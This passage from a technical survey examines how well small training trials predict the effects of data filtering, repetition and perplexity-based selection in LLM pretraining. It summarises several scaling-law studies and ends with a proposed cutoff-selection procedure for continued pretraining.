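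How well small trials predict also depends on what they measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that small models often score near chance on benchmarks, and that their loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several benchmarks by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer. With that measure, trials using 0.01% of the target compute ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly on tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag.

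The learning rate can also change which dataset does better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a filtered web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The filtered corpus did better at one common learning rate, but the more strictly deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher one.

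They explain this with the effect of a single update on the test loss. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient on the training text, $g_{\text{test}}$ the gradient on the test text and $H$ the curvature of the test loss, the change is roughly

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{T} H g$$

The first term measures how well the training text moves the model in the direction that would improve it on the test text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can change how the corpora rank. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running trials with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 corpora, the rank correlation between small models and larger, separately tuned ones rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92 when the small models' learning rate fell below $10^{-4}$.

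All of these runs made a single pass over their data. A model that learns very slowly also memorises little, so a trial of this kind would probably not show the harm from repeating data, which is the main drawback of a strict filter.

### Filtering changes the shape of the loss curve

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied why rankings change with scale. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 of them filtered and nine rewritten by a language model. They trained more than 2,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted the usual law to each version:

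$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (The paper's first equation swaps the two letters, but its plots use them this way.) Ideally, a filter would lower the coefficients $A$ and $B$, which reduces the loss at every scale, and raise the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which makes the loss fall faster with scale. But across the filtered versions, coefficients and exponents tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between $A$ and $\alpha$ and 0.96 between $B$ and $\beta$. A filter can therefore do badly in a small trial and well in a large run, or the reverse.

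The fits Lovelace and colleagues made for FineWeb and the stricter FineWeb-Edu show the same pattern. Filtering raised $B$ from 4,964 to 8,776 and $\beta$ from 0.427 to 0.459. With these values, the data term is larger for the filtered text only below about 57 million training tokens, and most trials run longer than that. In QualityPajama, by contrast, the curves cross at the scale of today's largest training runs.

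The ranking also depends on which resource is scarce. The table uses the constants Ardalani and colleagues reported for five of their corpora. Each row adds a filter to the row above it, except the last two, which each add a filter to the third row.

| Filters | $10^{24}$ operations, best model size | 10B tokens, unlimited model size | 10B parameters, unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
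| Also offensive pages | 2.9 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Also badly formed text | 3.7 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Also pages with few important links | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Or, instead, exact duplicates | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The corpus without offensive pages ranks second at fixed compute, last at fixed data and first at fixed model size. The losses are not believable, since 0.4 is far too low for ordinary text and 10.4 is close to blind guessing. The constants are rounded, and every column extrapolates beyond the runs it is based on. The table shows how much a ranking can depend on whether compute, data or model size is fixed, but it isn't a guide to which filter to use.

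Researchers also disagree about whether the best cutoff changes with compute in a regular way. The Apple experiments described earlier produced a rule in which the best share to keep rises steadily with compute. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the cutoff across several model sizes and run lengths and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the results differ because the Apple rule relies on extrapolation.

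### The repeats that a short trial leaves out

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) identify one reason that small trials fail when good text is scarce. They mixed about 117 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, with fresh web text, and trained models from scratch on 3.7 billion tokens of the mixture. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mix was 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over those articles.

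An ordinary trial at a sixteenth of the length has 234 million training tokens. Even if the mix were all WikiText, the trial would make only two passes over it, which does almost no harm. The trial therefore led to a mix with as much WikiText as possible and no web text, when the best share of web text was 0.85.

Their correction is to shrink the sources along with the run. If the full run has $T$ training tokens and a source with $n$ unique tokens makes up a share $h$ of them, then a trial $S$ times shorter, on a random $1/S$ of the source, has

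$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{Th}{n}$$

passes, the same as the full run. The table shows how far each kind of trial, at a sixteenth of the full length, was from the best share of web text.

| Parameters | Scarce source | Ordinary trial | Matched trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | WikiText | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124M | WikiText | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 757M | WikiText | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17B | WikiText | 0.85 | 0.10 |
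| 1.17B | Medical abstracts | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Matching failed for the smallest model. In the full run, that model did best when WikiText made up three-quarters of the mix, which meant about 24 passes over it, so a trial in which WikiText alone did best was not far wrong. The matched trial had only about 7 million distinct WikiText tokens, too few for a small model to learn much from.

Each matched trial used about 6% of the full run's tokens, but each mix needed its own trial, so testing ten mixes would take more than half as many tokens as the full run. Ordinary trials also became accurate once the researchers extrapolated from several lengths. Using three or four lengths made them more accurate than matched trials for the 1.17-billion-parameter model on WikiText, but one run at each length added up to 44% of the full run for three lengths and 94% for four. Matching is most useful to someone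 who can run only short trials.

Zhou and colleagues varied the mix rather than the strictness of a filter, but a stricter filter causes the same mismatch. Sedova and colleagues found that overfitting began after the same number of passes whether the repetition came from a small corpus or a large share in the mix, which is a good reason to match the number of passes.

However, a matched trial with the same model has fewer unique tokens per parameter. The overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues grows as that ratio falls, so it would be 16 times as large in a trial at a sixteenth of the size. The penalty was fitted to runs without fresh text and probably overstates the problem for mixtures, but matched trials did tend to favor too much web text. With two scarce sources, relying on a single matched trial gave 75% web text for the 124-million-parameter model, where 45% was best, and 85%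 for the 757-million-parameter model, where 65% was best. Relying on a matched trial may therefore make the filter too loose, while relying on an ordinary trial may make it too strict.

Trials with smaller models have a related problem, because the best number of passes over the data can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models from scratch on a mix in which 80% of the tokens came from a 100-million-token target corpus. When that corpus was mathematical text, 16 passes beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model, but at 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 with half the training.

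They got useful predictions by choosing a shortlist instead of a single number of passes. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measured the gap between the loss for each number of passes and the best loss at that size. They then fitted a line for each number of passes, relating the gap to the logarithm of model size, and kept the three numbers with the lowest predicted gaps. On medical and legal text, the shortlist contained the best of the seven numbers tested at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Choosing the best number at 80 million parameters instead would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text.

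### InfoLaw: quality and repetition in one formula

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, try to predict the result of any filter without a trial of that filter. They divided deduplicated web text into six quality bands: the top 5%, the next 15%, and four bands of 20%. Their formula adds up the information that a model gains from each band:

$$I = \ln K \sum_{d=0}^{5} f_d\, M_d \left(1 - e^{-\lambda R_d/\ln K}\right)$$

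$$L = 3.74\, I^{-0.044}$$

The inputs are the number of training tokens $K$, the unique tokens $M_d$ from each band, and the average number of passes $R_d$ over them. The density $f_d = e^{-0.922d}$ is the value of a token in band $d$, which is 1 in the top band, 0.40 in the next and 0.16 in the third. The rate $\lambda$ is $0.140 \ln N + 0.018$, where $N$ here is the model's computation per token. Because $\lambda$ rises with model size, a larger model gains more from the first pass and stops benefiting from repeated text sooner. The loss $L$ is calculated from scores on five question-answering benchmarks, converted to a smoother measure.

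The researchers fitted the constants to 27 runs that trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch. They then predicted results for new mixes and for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens. The mean error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

These errors are small, but the differences between filters can be small too. Across 25 new mixes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76. Under Viola's bound, a correlation below about 0.94 does not rule out choosing the worst of 25 candidates. The formula predicts a run's approximate loss well but ranks similar mixes only moderately well.

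The fitted constants also give an estimate of when to loosen a filter. After about eight passes over the top 5%, another pass is less valuable than a first pass over the next 15%. This holds for models of 1.2 to 7 billion parameters and runs of a few hundred billion tokens. The table shows the best mixes that Liu and colleagues calculated for a pool of 500 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
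|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 300B | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 1.2B | 1T | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 7B | 300B | 55% | 44% | under 1% |
| 7B | 1T | 40% | 39% | 21% |

Larger models and longer runs need looser filters, but even the last mix draws nearly all its text from the best 40% of the pool. The researchers tested one calculated mix, for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it outperformed the preset mixes they compared it with. Those presets all left out the bottom 20% of the pool, so the results provide little evidence about the worst text.

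The densities may not carry over to other pools. A check on RefinedWeb found almost the same decline in value from band to band, but that corpus also comes from Common Crawl. More importantly for continued pretraining, the formula starts counting information from zero, so a pretrained model would need new fits for both the value of each band and the speed at which repeats lose value.

### Using the base model's own perplexity

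Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, developed their formula for continued pretraining. They measure how well the base model already predicts each piece of candidate text. Text with very low perplexity is probably familiar, and text with very high perplexity is often garbled or too hard to learn from. For a selection of $D$ tokens, the predicted loss is

$$L = E + \frac{D_c}{\mu^{\alpha_0+\alpha_1\sigma}\;\sigma^{\beta_0+\beta_1\mu}\;D^{\alpha_D}}$$

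where $\mu$ is the mean perplexity and $\sigma$ its spread. (The paper calls $\sigma$ the variance in some places and the standard deviation in others.) The remaining letters are constants fitted to trial runs. The terms $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ let the best mean depend on the spread, because the researchers found that neither had a simple effect alone.

If $Q$ is the part of the denominator that depends on perplexity, the formula predicts that a tenth of the corpus works better than the whole when the tenth's $Q$ is more than $10^{\alpha_D}$ times the whole corpus's. The formula could therefore help decide how much text to keep, though it treats every token as new.

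To use it, the researchers ran trials on selections from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, with different perplexity profiles. They fitted the constants to 90% of the selections, and the results for the other 10% lay close to the curve. They then found the mean and spread of perplexity with the lowest predicted loss, and built a training set one chunk at a time, always adding the chunk that brought the set closest to those values.

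| Text for continued pretraining of Qwen3-14B-Base | Medical average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.32 | 84.16 |
| Random | 71.34 | 83.94 |
| Low perplexity | 71.22 | 83.99 |
| High perplexity | 70.56 | 83.94 |
| Chosen with the formula | 72.48 | 84.16 |

The result supports the formula only weakly, because about four-fifths of the 1.1-point gain over random text comes from two of the ten medical tests. On one of those, the scores of 57.89% and 63.16% fit 11 and 12 correct answers out of 19, so the difference may be a single question. The score on the other rose by 4.7 points, which is more convincing.

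High-perplexity text did worse than random text here, but Zhao and colleagues found that it did better on medical papers with two other base models. The best range probably depends on what the base model has already learned, so each project would need to fit its own range. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so fluent but false text could fall within the best range.

### A procedure for one model, one pool and a fixed budget

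No published study has tested the procedure below as a whole in continued pretraining. It combines the from-scratch results with the developer's budget. Suppose the pool has 10 billion tokens and the full run will train on 20 billion, including 4 billion of general text to limit forgetting. That leaves 16 billion training tokens for text from the pool.

| Text kept | Unique tokens | Passes in the full run | Unique tokens in a matched trial |
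|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.5B | 32 | 31M |
| Top 10% | 1B | 16 | 63M |
| Top 20% | 2B | 8 | 125M |
| Top 40% | 4B | 4 | 250M |
| Everything | 10B | 1.6 | 625M |

1. Remove duplicates, score every document and fill in a table like this one. Drop any cutoff that needs more than about 20 passes, which here rules out the top 5%. Try the whole pool only if the full run would cover it several times, because in from-scratch experiments a pool of this size needed about ten passes to win.

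2. Train the base model on each of the three remaining cutoffs for a sixteenth of the full length, or 1.25 billion tokens. Use a random sixteenth of the documents, including the general text, so that the number of passes matches the full run. Keep the share of general text the same, give every run a complete learning-rate schedule and try the same few learning rates for each cutoff. Compare the models by the probability they give to correct answers in the target domain, and check general tests for forgetting.

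3. Run the best two cutoffs again at the same length, but sample from all of their text. These trials understate the harm from repetition, while the matched ones probably overstate it. If the stricter filter wins even the matched comparison, use it. If the looser filter wins even the unmatched one, use that. If each wins the comparison that favours it, choose a cutoff between them or run a matched trial twice as long. Loosen the filter if the stricter one's lead shrinks.

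4. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, take the looser filter, which repeats less and keeps more topics. The trials don't show whether size or composition caused a difference. Answering that takes the controls in the previous section's table.

5. During the full run, track loss on held-out text from the target domain. If it starts to rise with several passes still to go, add the next band of documents for the remainder.

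With one learning rate per cutoff, the five trials take 6.25 billion tokens, so the whole project needs about 26 billion. If the base model has a smaller version, trials on that version can narrow down the cutoffs with much less compute, as long as at least two cutoffs are then tested on the real model. If the training budget doubles after the trials, a looser filter may be needed because the number of passes over the data also doubles. In this example, the top 20% would go from eight passes to 16.
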